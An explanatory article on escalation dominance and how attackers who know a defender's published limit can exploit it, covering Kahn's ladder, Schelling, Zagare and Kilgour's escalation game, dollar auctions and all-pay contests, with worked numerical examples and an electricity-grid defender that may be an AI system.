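# Escalation dominance against defenders committed to low-impact responses

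## What escalation dominance and a low-impact commitment are

A side has escalation dominance when it can raise a conflict to a level its opponent cannot or will not match. The term comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, but the same position can arise wherever one party is prepared to do more damage than the other.

For example, an attacker might break into an electricity company's network and seize some of the machines that control the regional grid. The defender, which could be a team of engineers or an AI system acting for them, can isolate those machines one by one and restore them from backups. Shutting down the whole region would remove the attacker at once, but the company has a published rule against cutting power to a city, even for an hour. The attacker threatens to black out the city itself unless the defender leaves the seized machines alone. The rule allows the defender no stronger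 response, and the attacker knew this before breaking in.

A low-impact commitment is a standing rule against actions with large or irreversible effects. The defender's limit is the highest level of impact, cost or risk it will accept in its own responses. The question is whether such a commitment means that any attacker willing to go past the limit will win, or that only some attackers will, under some conditions.

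### Kahn's definition and his ladder

Herman Kahn, an American strategist who worked at the RAND Corporation and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, introduced the term "escalation dominance" in *On Escalation* (1965). Miles (2018), in *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*, quotes Kahn's description of it as a capacity that allows a side, other things being equal, "to enjoy marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". By this definition, a side can dominate at one level of violence and be weaker at the next. Miles, who worked on deterrence policy in the Pentagon, concludes that a side losing at one level has a reason to escalate if it expects to do better at a higher one.

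The ladder is a list of 44 levels of conflict, which Kahn called rungs. More than half involve some use of nuclear weapons. He sorted the rungs into seven groups, separated by named thresholds that both sides would notice someone crossing. *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022) gives the full list. An outline follows, from the bottom up.

| Group | Rungs | Examples | Threshold above the group |
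|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force, mobilisation, harassing violence | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war, evacuation of about 70 percent | Central sanctuary (the homelands of the great powers) |
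| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attacks on property or population | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Attacks on the other side's forces | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Attacks on cities, ending in "spasm or insensate war" | None |

In 1960 Kahn still wrote as though escalation would probably run out of control. According to a Prospect article on his escalation ladder, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave reason to think that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. In passages collected in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn calls the ladder a methodological device, a list of options for a strategist in a two-sided confrontation. He did not suppose that every crisis would follow the rungs in order.

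A RAND group that tried in 1984 to build escalation into automated war games judged the escalation ladder too inflexible and too Western, and objected that it measures conflict only by its level of violence. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, adds that the order of the rungs is often unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether the first poison gas attack on a military target is worse than the first conventional bombing of a city. The study concludes that thresholds exist in the minds of the participants. This matters for a defender that limits its responses, because it sets the limit by its own ranking of harms, and the attacker may rank them differently.

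Escalation dominance has no standard formal definition either. To describe a conflict, a game theorist must specify the players, their strategies and the payoffs, then choose an equilibrium concept to predict the outcome. Omar AlUbaydli explains in *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* (Derasat, 2026) that the term developed in a neighbouring discipline that did not require these steps, and that it remains a rule of thumb for judging which side has the advantage.

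Informal definitions of escalation dominance differ. For Morgan and colleagues, a side has escalation dominance when it can escalate in ways that harm its adversary, while the adversary either cannot escalate in return or would not improve its position by doing so. The US Air Force doctrine of 2003, which they quote, adds that the adversary must also be unable to neutralise the harm. Under the Air Force's definition, no one would have escalation dominance over an electricity company that could restore power within minutes, even if the company never struck back. Kahn gave a more demanding definition in a book published in 1984, after his death. He wrote that American dominance over the Soviet Union required Soviet leaders always to prefer conciliation to further conflict. This definition depends on the weaker side's preferences, and it comes closest to describing the electricity company's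 predicament.

### Greater capability and greater willingness

A side can hold escalation dominance because it has better weapons or because it is willing to do things its opponent is not. Nuclear strategists have argued mostly about weapons, and critics strongly object to dominance as a goal for nuclear states. According to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed such dominance was achievable or safe.

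The low-impact defender is limited by what it is willing to do. The electricity company could shut down the region but has ruled that out. In the military case, Morgan and colleagues write that insurgents often have an advantage in escalation because Americans are averse to killing large numbers of civilians, not because American forces lack combat power. Kahn made a similar point in 1965 about the wars of decolonisation, writing that the colonial power hardly ever lacked the physical means to suppress the nationalist movement indefinitely.

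Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, explains the point in terms of resolve, meaning the losses or risk a side will accept to get its way. He argues that in a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might see the survival of their regime at stake, while the United States would be defending more abstract interests in order and credibility. Superior forces would not settle such a contest. Miles, who is more favorable to escalation dominance, concedes that an opponent that accepts risk may still escalate, gambling that the stronger side will give way before suffering the losses needed to win.

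*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, takes an extreme case from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who makes explosives for a group of anarchists walks past the London police every day. The police are stronger by any measure of force, but he is safe from them for two reasons. They will not shoot him from a distance, because that would betray their own morality and serve the anarchists' cause. They dare not seize him, because he keeps his hand on the detonator of a flask of nitroglycerin and they believe he would blow himself up.

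### Why a defender would accept a limit

Despite this disadvantage, the designer of an AI system may commit it to restraint, mainly to guard against errors in its goals. Nobody can write down everything that people value, and a system that pursues an incomplete goal by drastic means can do great harm before anyone notices the omission. Small or reversible actions leave people time to correct the goal. One technical approach is to add an impact penalty to the system's objective, a term that subtracts value for side effects on the world.

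The defender's errors can also come from deception. The alarm in the control room may be false, or the attacker may have staged it. If the defender would shut down the region's power whenever an intrusion looked serious enough, an attacker could cause a blackout by faking one. A firm rule against cutting the power prevents this, though it may give attackers other options.

A state's public has further reasons for restraint. Kahn, who was no pacifist, warned in 1960 against forces that look "trigger-happy", because the Soviet Union seemed most likely to strike if it expected to be struck. In his analysis of surprise attack, Schelling likewise argues that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike first. Visible restraint removes that reason. Kahn also thought that governments should hesitate to break conventions such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, because a broken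 convention can seldom be restored. A state that breaks one for a local advantage may have to live without it for decades.

These reasons hold even when the defender is neither weak nor timid. They apply most strongly to defenders with great power and imperfect judgement, which is why the rule appeals to people who design powerful AI systems.

### Deterrence, compellence and credible threats

The terms for how attackers and defenders coerce each other come largely from Schelling. In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle (2020) traces the modern study of coercion to Schelling's *Arms and Influence*.

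Deterrence means using a threat to keep someone from starting something. The deterring side acts first, for example by laying a minefield or announcing how it will respond, then waits, and nothing happens if the threat works. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced, means using threats to make someone act or give something up. It is more demanding because the threatening side usually has to begin the harmful action itself and be able to sustain it until the other side complies. The threatening side also has to set a deadline, and it must be able to stop when its demand is met, or the other side gains nothing by complying.

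The order of events can turn compellence into deterrence. If the intruder in the electricity network had demanded that the company hand over its control machines, it would have been attempting compellence. Because it seized the machines first and then warned the engineers to leave them alone, it only needs to deter them. In Schelling's illustration, a driver who has already blocked the road with a parked car can sit still, and whoever wants to get past must decide whether to collide.

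Deterrence can work by punishment, which threatens harm in return for an attack, or by denial, which makes an attack so unlikely to succeed that it isn't worth trying. A low-impact commitment rules out most serious punishment. It still allows many forms of denial, because backups, spare equipment and well-guarded accounts do no large harm to anyone.

A threat is credible if the party making it would prefer to carry it out when the moment came, or would have no choice. Some threats are credible without any effort. Schelling remarks that nobody supposed Churchill had stayed up calculating whether the British should really fight on the beaches. The classic way to make other threats credible is to destroy one's own alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to plan for a fight. Attackers also need their threats to be credible. Schelling describes a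 film scene in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden, until the mate points out that the captive cannot tell him with his throat cut. An intruder whose only leverage over a company is the ability to black out a city has a similar problem, because causing the blackout would use up that leverage.

### Limited response, refusal to concede, and what the attacker knows

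A low-impact commitment limits how forcefully a defender will respond, not how much it will concede. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how tough the defender is, but a defender can commit to low-impact responses and still refuse to concede, or make concessions without any such commitment.

In June 1945 French forces under de Gaulle held a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Expelling them by force would have been ruinous for the alliance. President Truman instead notified de Gaulle that the French army, which depended on American supplies, would get no more until it left. Schelling reports that this worked. Truman's response was limited and reversible, and he conceded nothing.

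Gandhi's followers went further when they lay down on railway tracks. They set the lowest possible limit, threatening no harm to anyone else, but they refused to move, and the trains stopped. According to Schelling, the threat becomes fully credible once only the driver can prevent the bloodshed. The tactic depends on a driver who does not want to kill, and an attacker who has already threatened a city may not share that reluctance. Still, the example shows that a commitment can be firm even when its limit on harm is very low. The reverse is also familiar. Schelling notes that governments have sincerely made drastic threats and then changed their minds when the time came to act.

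Schelling describes commitment as surrendering options. A defender can commit to a limit by giving up drastic responses, or commit to refusing concessions by giving up the option of yielding. The electricity company in the example has made only the first commitment, so it can still yield.

What the attacker knows also matters. In Kahn's account, a side holds back from escalating mostly because it fears that the other side will react or overreact, not because of the drawbacks of the step itself. An attacker who knows the defender's limit has lost most of that fear. It may learn the limit from a published policy, as in the example, or through what Schelling calls erosion, in which it makes a small trespass, passes it off as an accident if it meets resistance, and goes a little further if it does not. Knowing that the defender will refuse to concede has the opposite effect, because the attacker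 then expects no reward from a threat. Fitzsimmons observes that superiority is no use to a state whose rival fails to recognise it. The same is true of a refusal to concede, since an attacker that wrongly expects the defender to give in may still cause the blackout.

The attacker's advantage therefore requires both that the attacker knows the defender's limit and that the defender is willing to concede. If the company would give in but has kept its rule secret, the intruder must allow for a regional shutdown that ends the whole operation. If the rule is public but the engineers will keep isolating machines whatever happens, and the intruder believes this, then threatening a blackout gets it nothing from the company, though it could still black out the city out of malice or for some other purpose. Because the intruder already holds some of the machines, the engineers have to keep working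 to refuse it. If they stop and wait, they concede what it has taken.

The war in Ukraine is a rough parallel. Eight months after the invasion, an analysis in Georgetown Security Studies Review said Russia had a near monopoly on escalation, since Ukraine had little prospect of escalating further in response. Many of Russia's escalatory measures had nonetheless failed, either because they didn't convey enough risk or because Moscow had underestimated how much risk Ukrainians would tolerate. Ukraine was short of means and had made no low-impact commitment, so the case is evidence only about whether a defender facing escalation dominance will concede. Ukraine suffered for refusing, including through missile attacks on civilians far from the front.

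## The escalation game when the attacker knows the defender's limit

Whether a defender with a limit should concede depends on what the attacker would do if the defender refused. Whether the attacker begins depends in turn on whether it expects a refusal. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) analyse such expectations using the Asymmetric Escalation Game, a model of how threats succeed and fail in conflicts with two levels of violence. With one change, the model also fits the electricity company's problem.

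### Moves, outcomes and preferences

In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) describe a game in which the attacker moves first and either leaves the status quo alone or makes a demand. The defender can then concede, respond in kind or escalate. Escalating means crossing a threshold that both sides recognise as a large step up in severity. If the defender responds in kind, the attacker can stop or escalate. If the attacker escalates, the defender has one last chance to escalate too. If the defender escalates first, the attacker must match it or back down.

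In the electricity example, the intruder makes its demand by seizing control machines and warning the engineers not to interfere. The company can respond in kind by isolating the machines one by one. The intruder escalates by blacking out the city, and the company would escalate by shutting down the region.

The game can end in six ways. The rankings run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

| Outcome | How it comes about | Attacker's ranking | Defender's ranking |
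|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The attacker makes no demand | 2 | 1 |
| Defender concedes | The defender gives in to the demand | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Limited conflict | The defender responds in kind and the attacker stops there | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Attacker wins by escalating | The attacker escalates and the defender does not match it | 3 | 5 or 6 |
| Defender wins by escalating | The defender escalates and the attacker backs down | 5 or 6 | 2 |
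| All-out conflict | Both sides escalate | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |

Kilgour and Zagare assume that each side would rather win than lose, and would rather do either at the lowest possible level of violence. They leave three preferences open because these determine whether a threat is credible. An attacker is Hard if it prefers all-out conflict to backing down, and Soft otherwise. A defender is labeled separately at two levels. It is Hard at the first if it prefers limited conflict to conceding, and Hard at the second if it would match the attacker's escalation rather than accept defeat. A Hard/Soft defender will fight at the lower level but not follow the attacker to the higher one.

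Zagare and Kilgour illustrate escalation dominance in their book with assumptions about preferences rather than weapons. In their game, a Hard attacker has escalation dominance over a defender who is Soft at the second level, because the attacker would go through with all-out conflict and the defender would not. Zagare (1992), in *NATO, Rational Escalation and Flexible Response*, extended the analysis to conflicts with three levels and found that escalation dominance at any level usually makes the status quo less stable. Credibility at the last level best predicted whether the status quo would survive, which puts a defender whose limit lies below that level at a disadvantage.

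### Solving the game from the end

Backward induction is a way of solving a game by starting with the last decision. The player who makes it picks the remaining outcome they prefer. Given that choice, we can work out what the player before them should do, and so on back to the first move.

Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, demonstrates the method on a smaller game with three moves. An attacker may make a demand, the defender may concede or resist, and an attacker that meets resistance may hold firm or back down. If both sides rank open conflict last, the attacker would back down at the final move, so the defender would resist. The attacker foresees this and makes no demand. If only the attacker's preference changes, so that it prefers conflict to backing down, it would hold firm and the defender would concede to avoid a fight. The attacker therefore makes its demand and gets what it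 wants. Neither version ends in conflict, but both outcomes depend on what the attacker would do if the defender resisted.

Kilgour and Zagare apply the same method to the larger game, assuming first that each side knows the other's preferences. Two kinds of attacker and four kinds of defender make eight pairings. The status quo survives in the four pairings with a Soft attacker and in the one where a Hard attacker meets a defender who is Hard at both levels. In the other three, the attacker makes its demand and the defender concedes at once. No pairing produces a limited conflict or any escalation. In lecture notes on a similar escalation game, Slantchev (2014) likewise finds that war cannot occur when both sides know everything relevant about each other.

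A Soft attacker is deterred even by a defender who is Soft at both levels, because the defender can escalate first. If the defender did so, the Soft attacker would back down and the defender would win. The attacker knows this, so it does not challenge the status quo.

### Removing the defender's option to escalate

In Zagare and Kilgour's game, the defender can always escalate, even when doing so would be unwise. A low-impact commitment removes that option, so the analysis below extends their game and is not one of their results.

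The game can again be solved by working backward from the end. If the attacker escalates after a response in kind, the defender has no reply and the attacker wins. Every attacker in the model, Hard or Soft, prefers winning this way to a limited conflict, so it would escalate. The defender can therefore concede now or lose at a higher level of violence, and every defender in the model prefers to concede. Knowing this, the attacker makes its demand.

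| Defender's type | Against a Hard attacker | Against a Soft attacker | Against either, once the defender cannot escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard/Hard | Status quo | Status quo | Concession |
| Hard/Soft | Concession | Status quo | Concession |
| Soft/Hard | Concession | Status quo | Concession |
| Soft/Soft | Concession | Status quo | Concession |

A Hard/Soft defender loses nothing by making the commitment against a Hard attacker, because it would have conceded anyway, but it is worse off against a Soft attacker. An intruder that would abandon the machines if the company shut down the region has nothing to fear once the company rules out the shutdown. A known limit can strengthen existing attackers and also encourage new ones, because it makes the attempt safe for people who would never risk an all-out conflict.

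### A worked example

Working out how strong the attacker's advantage is, or what would remove it, requires numerical values for the outcomes, not just rankings. The values below are illustrative and do not come from Zagare and Kilgour.

Suppose an attacker and a defender are contesting a prize worth 10 to whoever ends up with it. If the attacker doesn't escalate and the defender responds in kind, the defender keeps the prize but loses 4 in the fighting, while the attacker gains nothing and loses 1. If the attacker escalates, it loses 4 in the fighting, does 8 worth of harm to the defender, and wins the prize with probability q. The defender will respond in kind but has no reply to escalation, and the attacker knows this.

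| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 10 |
| Concession | 10 | 0 |
| Conflict in kind | −1 | 6 |
| Escalated attack | 10q − 4 | 10(1 − q) − 8 |

Suppose an escalated attack is certain to succeed (q = 1). At the last move, the attacker would get 6 from escalating and −1 from leaving the conflict where it is, so it would escalate. The defender would therefore get −8 from resisting and 0 from conceding, so it would concede. The attacker gets 10 from making its demand and 0 from the status quo, so it makes the demand. The defender concedes immediately, and no escalated attack occurs.

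This works only if the probability that escalation succeeds, q, is high enough. The attacker prefers escalation to a conflict in kind only if 10q − 4 > −1, so q must be above 0.3. If q is lower, the attacker would not escalate, and the defender can resist and get 6 instead of 0. The attacker then never starts, because it would lose 1. At exactly 0.3, the attacker is indifferent and either outcome is possible.

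Immediate concession depends on three inequalities:

- The attacker prefers a concession to the status quo (10 > 0).
- Once the defender resists, the attacker prefers escalating to continuing in kind (10q − 4 > −1, so q > 0.3).
- The defender prefers conceding to suffering the escalated attack (0 > 10(1 − q) − 8, so q > 0.2).

Deterrence below 0.3 needs two more:

- The defender prefers conflict in kind to conceding (6 > 0).
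- The attacker prefers the status quo to conflict in kind (0 > −1).

The last condition fails when the defender's limited response does not hurt the attacker enough. Kilgour and Zagare give the example of Belgium in 1914. Germany preferred to invade whether or not the Belgians resisted, so even a credible threat to resist could not have deterred it.

Escalation does not occur here because the third inequality holds. If the escalated attack did 5 worth of harm instead of 8, the defender would resist whenever q was below 0.5, and the attacker would still gain from beginning and then escalating whenever q was above 0.4. With q between 0.4 and 0.5, the attacker would make its demand, the defender would resist and the attacker would escalate, even though both sides knew all the payoffs from the start. Kilgour and Zagare's finding that escalation never occurs under full knowledge depends on their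 assumption that every defender would rather concede than suffer escalation.

This makes the historical record hard to interpret. A long run of demands met without violence could mean that attackers had no serious threat to make, or that their threat was so strong that nobody tested it. In the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina and demanded that Russia and Serbia accept it. Russia was still recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and gave way. Austria-Hungary did not carry out the invasion of Serbia it was preparing, but fear of war did much to produce the concession. Russia was constrained by weakness rather than by a commitment to restraint, but the two are equivalent in the game if the attacker knows that the defender will not escalate.

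### What success means, and what refusing can achieve

The probability q covers two kinds of attack. Some succeed whether or not the defender gives in, as when a burglar blows open a safe and takes the money. Others, such as causing a blackout, succeed only if the company gives in afterwards, so q is close to zero against engineers who would keep isolating machines anyway.

Now suppose the defender has credibly bound itself never to concede and to respond in kind whatever happens. If the harm is 8, as in the original example, the attacker begins only if it prefers the escalated attack to the status quo, which requires q to be above 0.4. When q is between 0.3 and 0.4, the defender keeps the prize without a fight, whereas it would have lost the prize if it had been free to concede. When q is above 0.4, the commitment brings on the attack it was supposed to prevent. At q = 1, the defender ends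 up with −8 but would have had 0 if it had conceded.

Kilgour and Zagare's ranking would make refusal much more powerful. Their attacker prefers the status quo to winning by escalation, because it takes into account what it would lose by escalating. It would therefore leave alone any defender it knew would never concede, even one with no means of escalating. The example has the same ranking only when q is between 0.3 and 0.4, and at q = 1 the attacker prefers winning by escalation to the status quo. A low-impact defender deciding whether to refuse needs to know which kind of attacker it faces. Refusal may deter an attacker that is relying on a quick concession, but it will not deter one that would do better by carrying out its threat than by accepting the status quo.

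The game also ends with the first concession. If giving in encouraged further demands, conceding would be worth less than 0 to the defender. If it were worth less than −8, the defender would resist at q = 1, but resistance alone would not deter the attacker, who would still gain 6 by escalating.

### When the attacker doubts the limit

So far the attacker has been certain that the defender will not escalate. Now suppose it thinks that, with probability p, the defender has no limit and would answer an escalated attack with a disaster worth −30 to the attacker. With probability 1 − p the defender is limited, as before. Both kinds of defender resist the initial demand, so the attacker learns nothing from the resistance. We keep q at 1, the worst case for a limited defender.

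If the attacker escalates, it expects 6 × (1 − p) − 30p, or 6 − 36p. If it stays at the lower level, it gets −1. It therefore holds back when 6 − 36p ≤ −1, which is when p is at least 7/36, or about 19 percent. A limited defender can then resist safely, and it would, because it gets 6 from a conflict in kind and 0 from conceding. The attacker can expect only −1, so it leaves the status quo in place. The limited defender benefits, without changing what it is willing to do, because the attacker cannot tell it apart from a more dangerous one.

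Measures that make escalation less likely to succeed also reduce how much doubt the defender needs the attacker to have. The required doubt is about 15 percent at q = 0.8 and about 9 percent at q = 0.6. It also shrinks if the feared response is worse. With q = 1 and a disaster that means a loss of 100 for the attacker instead of 30, less than 7 percent is enough.

When the attacker's doubt is below 19 percent, the limited defender resists some of the time in equilibrium, and the attacker sometimes escalates in response. The limited defender cannot always resist, because the attacker would then escalate every time. If it always conceded, only an unlimited defender would ever resist, so the attacker would back off whenever it met resistance, and a limited defender would do better by resisting too.

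At p = 10 percent, a limited defender resists about 46 percent of the time, and the attacker escalates after three in seven refusals. Across both kinds of defender, about 49 percent of demands end in concession, 29 percent in a conflict in kind and 22 percent in escalation, including about 4 percent that end in the disaster. There was no escalation when the attacker was certain of the limit. The limited defender gains nothing on average from the added danger, since its bluffs succeed only often enough to match the 0 it would get by conceding.

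The defender does much better once p reaches about 17.7 percent. At that point fewer than one demand in eleven would win a concession, so a demand is not worth making and the defender keeps the full 10. Between 17.7 and 19 percent, the defender would still sometimes concede if challenged, but a rational attacker does not challenge it. A defender that creates only a little doubt about its limit may therefore get more fights and no better result, when somewhat more doubt would have prevented the demand.

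### Zagare and Kilgour's results under uncertainty

Zagare and Kilgour's own analysis of doubt is more general. In their model, each side knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the other's. They look for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after every move it observes. The attacker may doubt whether the defender would escalate, or whether it would respond at all.

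In Kilgour and Zagare's 2007 numerical illustration, the attacker gets 45 from winning by escalation and 40 from a limited conflict. All-out conflict is worth 25 to a Hard attacker and 0 to a Soft one. They do not state the result as a percentage, but their numbers imply thresholds like the 19 percent above. A Hard attacker holds back if it thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that a defender who has just resisted would also match its escalation. For a Soft attacker, about 11 percent is enough. Both these numbers and those in the worked example are arbitrary, so the two agree only on the mechanism.

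Their main finding concerns the Constrained Limited-Response Equilibrium, in which the attacker makes a demand because it expects the defender to concede, as most defenders do. Occasionally a defender responds in kind, and the surprised attacker stops because it concludes that a defender willing to fight at the lower level is probably willing to escalate too. A Hard/Soft defender, the type closest to a defender committed to low-impact responses, can respond in kind here because the attacker mistakes it for a Hard/Hard one. Of all the equilibria in the model, this is the kind in which a conflict is most likely to begin and stay limited.

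Unlike in the worked example, however, the attacker is not deterred from starting. In the example, every defender would respond in kind if that were safe, so an attacker afraid to escalate had no reason to begin. In Kilgour and Zagare's model, many defenders would concede even without the threat of escalation, and an attacker can profit by looking for them. With their numbers, starting is worthwhile if the chance of resistance is below two-thirds. A limited defender would therefore want attackers to be sure that it will respond in kind but unsure about its limit.

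In an Escalatory Limited-Response Equilibrium, the attacker again expects a concession and meets resistance, but it infers that the defender has probably reached its limit. A Hard attacker then sometimes escalates. The defender gives way if the inference is right, and an all-out conflict follows if it is wrong. A low-impact defender can be the one that gives way, but it cannot cause an all-out conflict because it will not escalate.

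An all-or-nothing defender can only concede or escalate, which is roughly the posture of the Eisenhower administration's doctrine of massive retaliation. In *Modeling Flexible Response*, a chapter of their 2000 book, Zagare and Kilgour argue that deterrence is even remotely plausible under this posture only if the attacker is probably Soft. A Hard attacker is likely to match the escalation, which makes the threat too dangerous to carry out. In an earlier article, *Modeling 'Massive Retaliation'* (1993), they found that uncertainty can make escalation and war rational under this posture, though neither occurs when the two sides know each other's preferences.

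A low-impact defender has only the smaller response, the reverse of an all-or-nothing defender. In the game, this is the worse position when the attacker knows the defender's options and preferences, because a low-impact defender deters nobody, while an all-or-nothing defender still deters Soft attackers. This comparison is an inference from the extended game, which has no penalty for escalating in error.

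A flexible defender keeps the threat of escalation and adds a credible response in kind, which was broadly the idea behind NATO's later policy of flexible response. Zagare and Kilgour (1995), in *Assessing Competing Defense Postures*, concluded that forces for limited conflict add little to overall stability. They found relatively rare conditions in which a no-first-use policy, a promise not to escalate first, might benefit the defender enough to justify it. Forces intended for fighting limited wars never benefited the defender. Their model slightly favours responses in kind, because it includes no advantage to the defender from escalating first in an all-out conflict, but they still found few situations in which such responses were part of an equilibrium.

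The finding about limited forces is discouraging for a low-impact defender, which can only respond in kind. The finding also concerns defenders who might still escalate. A no-first-use defender may answer escalation with escalation, which makes an attacker hesitate after meeting resistance. An attacker who knows that a low-impact defender will not escalate lacks this reason to hesitate.

Doubt about the defender's limit does not guarantee restraint either. For any combination of probabilities, Kilgour and Zagare's illustration has between two and six equilibria. In one of them, the No-Response Equilibrium, every defender concedes. Even a Hard/Hard defender prefers conceding to all-out conflict, so it will not resist if it expects the attacker to escalate. The attacker has no reason to expect strong defenders to resist, so it can treat any refusal as a bluff and would escalate. These expectations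 support each other and can persist at probabilities that would also support successful resistance. The worked example avoids this problem by assuming that an unlimited defender always resists. If attackers believed that even unlimited defenders usually concede, a 19 percent chance of meeting one would not protect a limited defender.

Kilgour and Zagare find examples of the surprised attacker in several real crises. France withdrew from the upper Nile in 1898 after Britain unexpectedly resisted at Fashoda, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 after an American blockade it had not foreseen. Zagare argues that Khrushchev gave way because he came to believe the United States was prepared to remove the missiles by force. The blockade was a limited response backed by the possibility of a much larger one.

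A 2011 study by the political scientist Stephen Quackenbush tested the theory more systematically by comparing its predictions with the behaviour of states. Zagare, who is defending his own theory, reports that the study found the predictions "generally supported by the empirical record". The study covered deterrence between states in general, so its findings do not necessarily apply to a defender that has publicly renounced escalation.

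## Contests decided by who accepts more cost or more risk

The Asymmetric Escalation Game has only two levels of violence, but many conflicts escalate in small steps. At each step, a side must commit a little more or give up. Economists model this as an auction in which the loser also pays its bid. The bids can be money, forces, losses or, in a nuclear crisis, a risk of disaster that both sides share. In this model, a defender's limit is the highest bid it will make.

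### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik described the dollar auction in 1971. Two people bid for a dollar and the higher bidder gets it, but both must pay what they bid. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) explains why this looks like a trap. A bidder who has offered 5 cents against a rival's 10 can drop out and lose 5 cents, or offer 15 in the hope of gaining 85. The same reasoning applies at every later bid, even after the bids pass a dollar, because whoever drops out loses everything they have bid. In experiments, the winning bid is usually considerably more than a dollar.

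In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (1986), Barry O'Neill found that rational bidders with known budgets would avoid the trap. If each bidder has $2.50 and bids must be in multiples of 5 cents, the first bidder should offer 60 cents and the other should stay silent.

We can derive the 60-cent figure by working backward from $2.50. Nobody would add a dollar or more to their bid to win a dollar, so the largest worthwhile raise is 95 cents. A bidder at $1.55 can therefore jump to $2.50, which the other cannot beat. A rival still below $1.55 would have to add at least a dollar to reach $2.50 first, so the rival gives up, which makes $1.55 a winning position. By the same reasoning, 60 cents is also a winning position, because it is 95 cents below $1.55. The first bidder bids 60 cents immediately and makes 40 cents.

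O'Neill concludes that the auction exploits some irrationality in the bidders and is not innately a trap. He compares them to governments in conflict, which also commit resources they will not get back.

A defender with a low limit is like a bidder with a small budget. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) models two bidders with unequal budgets who take turns. If they can raise only by the smallest step, the bidder with the larger budget wins for almost nothing, regardless of how much each wants the prize. The other bidder knows it would run out of money first, so it never starts. This is true even if both budgets far exceed the prize's value, because money already bid is gone and a contest could in principle run past that value. The paper credits Wolfgang Leininger with reaching essentially the same results in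 1991.

When bidders can raise by any amount, the bidder with the higher ceiling usually wins. A bidder's ceiling is its budget or the value it places on the prize, whichever is smaller. Dekel and colleagues found an exception that favours the first bidder. In their example, the first bidder values the prize at 10.5 and has a budget of 20, and the second values it at 13.5 and has a budget of 15. The first bidder opens with 3 and the second drops out, even though the second has the higher ceiling. The exception requires the first bidder to have the larger budget, so it does not help a defender with the smaller budget.

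In all these versions, as in the two-level game, the defender with a low limit gives up the prize without a fight.

This prediction depends on the bidders knowing each other's budgets and caring only about their own gains. Waniek and colleagues cite Gabrielle Demange's finding that when bidders are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. They also studied spiteful bidders, who value the opponent's losses as well as their own gains. A purely malicious bidder with the larger budget can make an unsuspecting opponent pay almost the full value of the prize without winning it. With the smaller budget, it can make the opponent spend more than the malicious bidder's entire budget. A defender with a firm limit has some protection, because it stops bidding at that limit even if an opponent tries to lure it further.

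### All-pay contests with a limit on one side

In many conflicts, each side must commit its resources before it sees what the other has committed. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2008) gives a general method for calculating each side's expected gain. A contestant's reach is the most it could bid without ending up worse off if it were certain to win. With two contestants and one prize, the threshold is the lower of the two reaches. A contestant's power is what it would gain by winning with a bid at the threshold. In almost all such contests, each side's expected gain is its power, or zero if its power is negative.

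Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each side, the defender will spend no more than 3, and ties go to the attacker. The defender's reach is 3 and the attacker's is 10, so the threshold is 3. The attacker expects to gain 10 − 3 = 7 and the defender 0. Siegel's proof requires costs to rise continuously. A hard limit violates this condition, but we can check the result directly.

Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the attacker always spent 3, the defender would spend nothing. The attacker would then do better by spending almost nothing, and the defender could beat it cheaply. In equilibrium, both choose at random:

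- The defender spends nothing 70 percent of the time. Otherwise it spends some amount between 0 and 3, with all amounts equally likely.
- The attacker spends exactly 3 on 70 percent of occasions. Otherwise it also spends some amount between 0 and 3, with all amounts equally likely.

An attacker who spends b wins with probability 0.7 + b/10, so it expects 10(0.7 + b/10) − b = 7 for any b up to 3. A defender who spends b, below 3, wins with probability b/10 and expects 10(b/10) − b = 0. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour. The defender can win only when both sides spend between 0 and 3, which happens 9 percent of the time. It spends more than the attacker in half of those cases, so it wins 4.5 percent of the time overall. On average, the defender spends 0.45 and the attacker spends 2.55.

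Wanting the prize more does not help the defender while its spending limit stays at 3. If the prize were worth 100 to the defender instead of 10, the attacker would spend the full 3 about 97 percent of the time to keep the defender out. The defender's expected gain would still be 0, and it would win less than half a percent of the time.

A higher limit makes the attacker's victory more expensive:

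| Defender's limit | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected gain | Defender spends nothing | Defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 70% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 18% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 40.5% |

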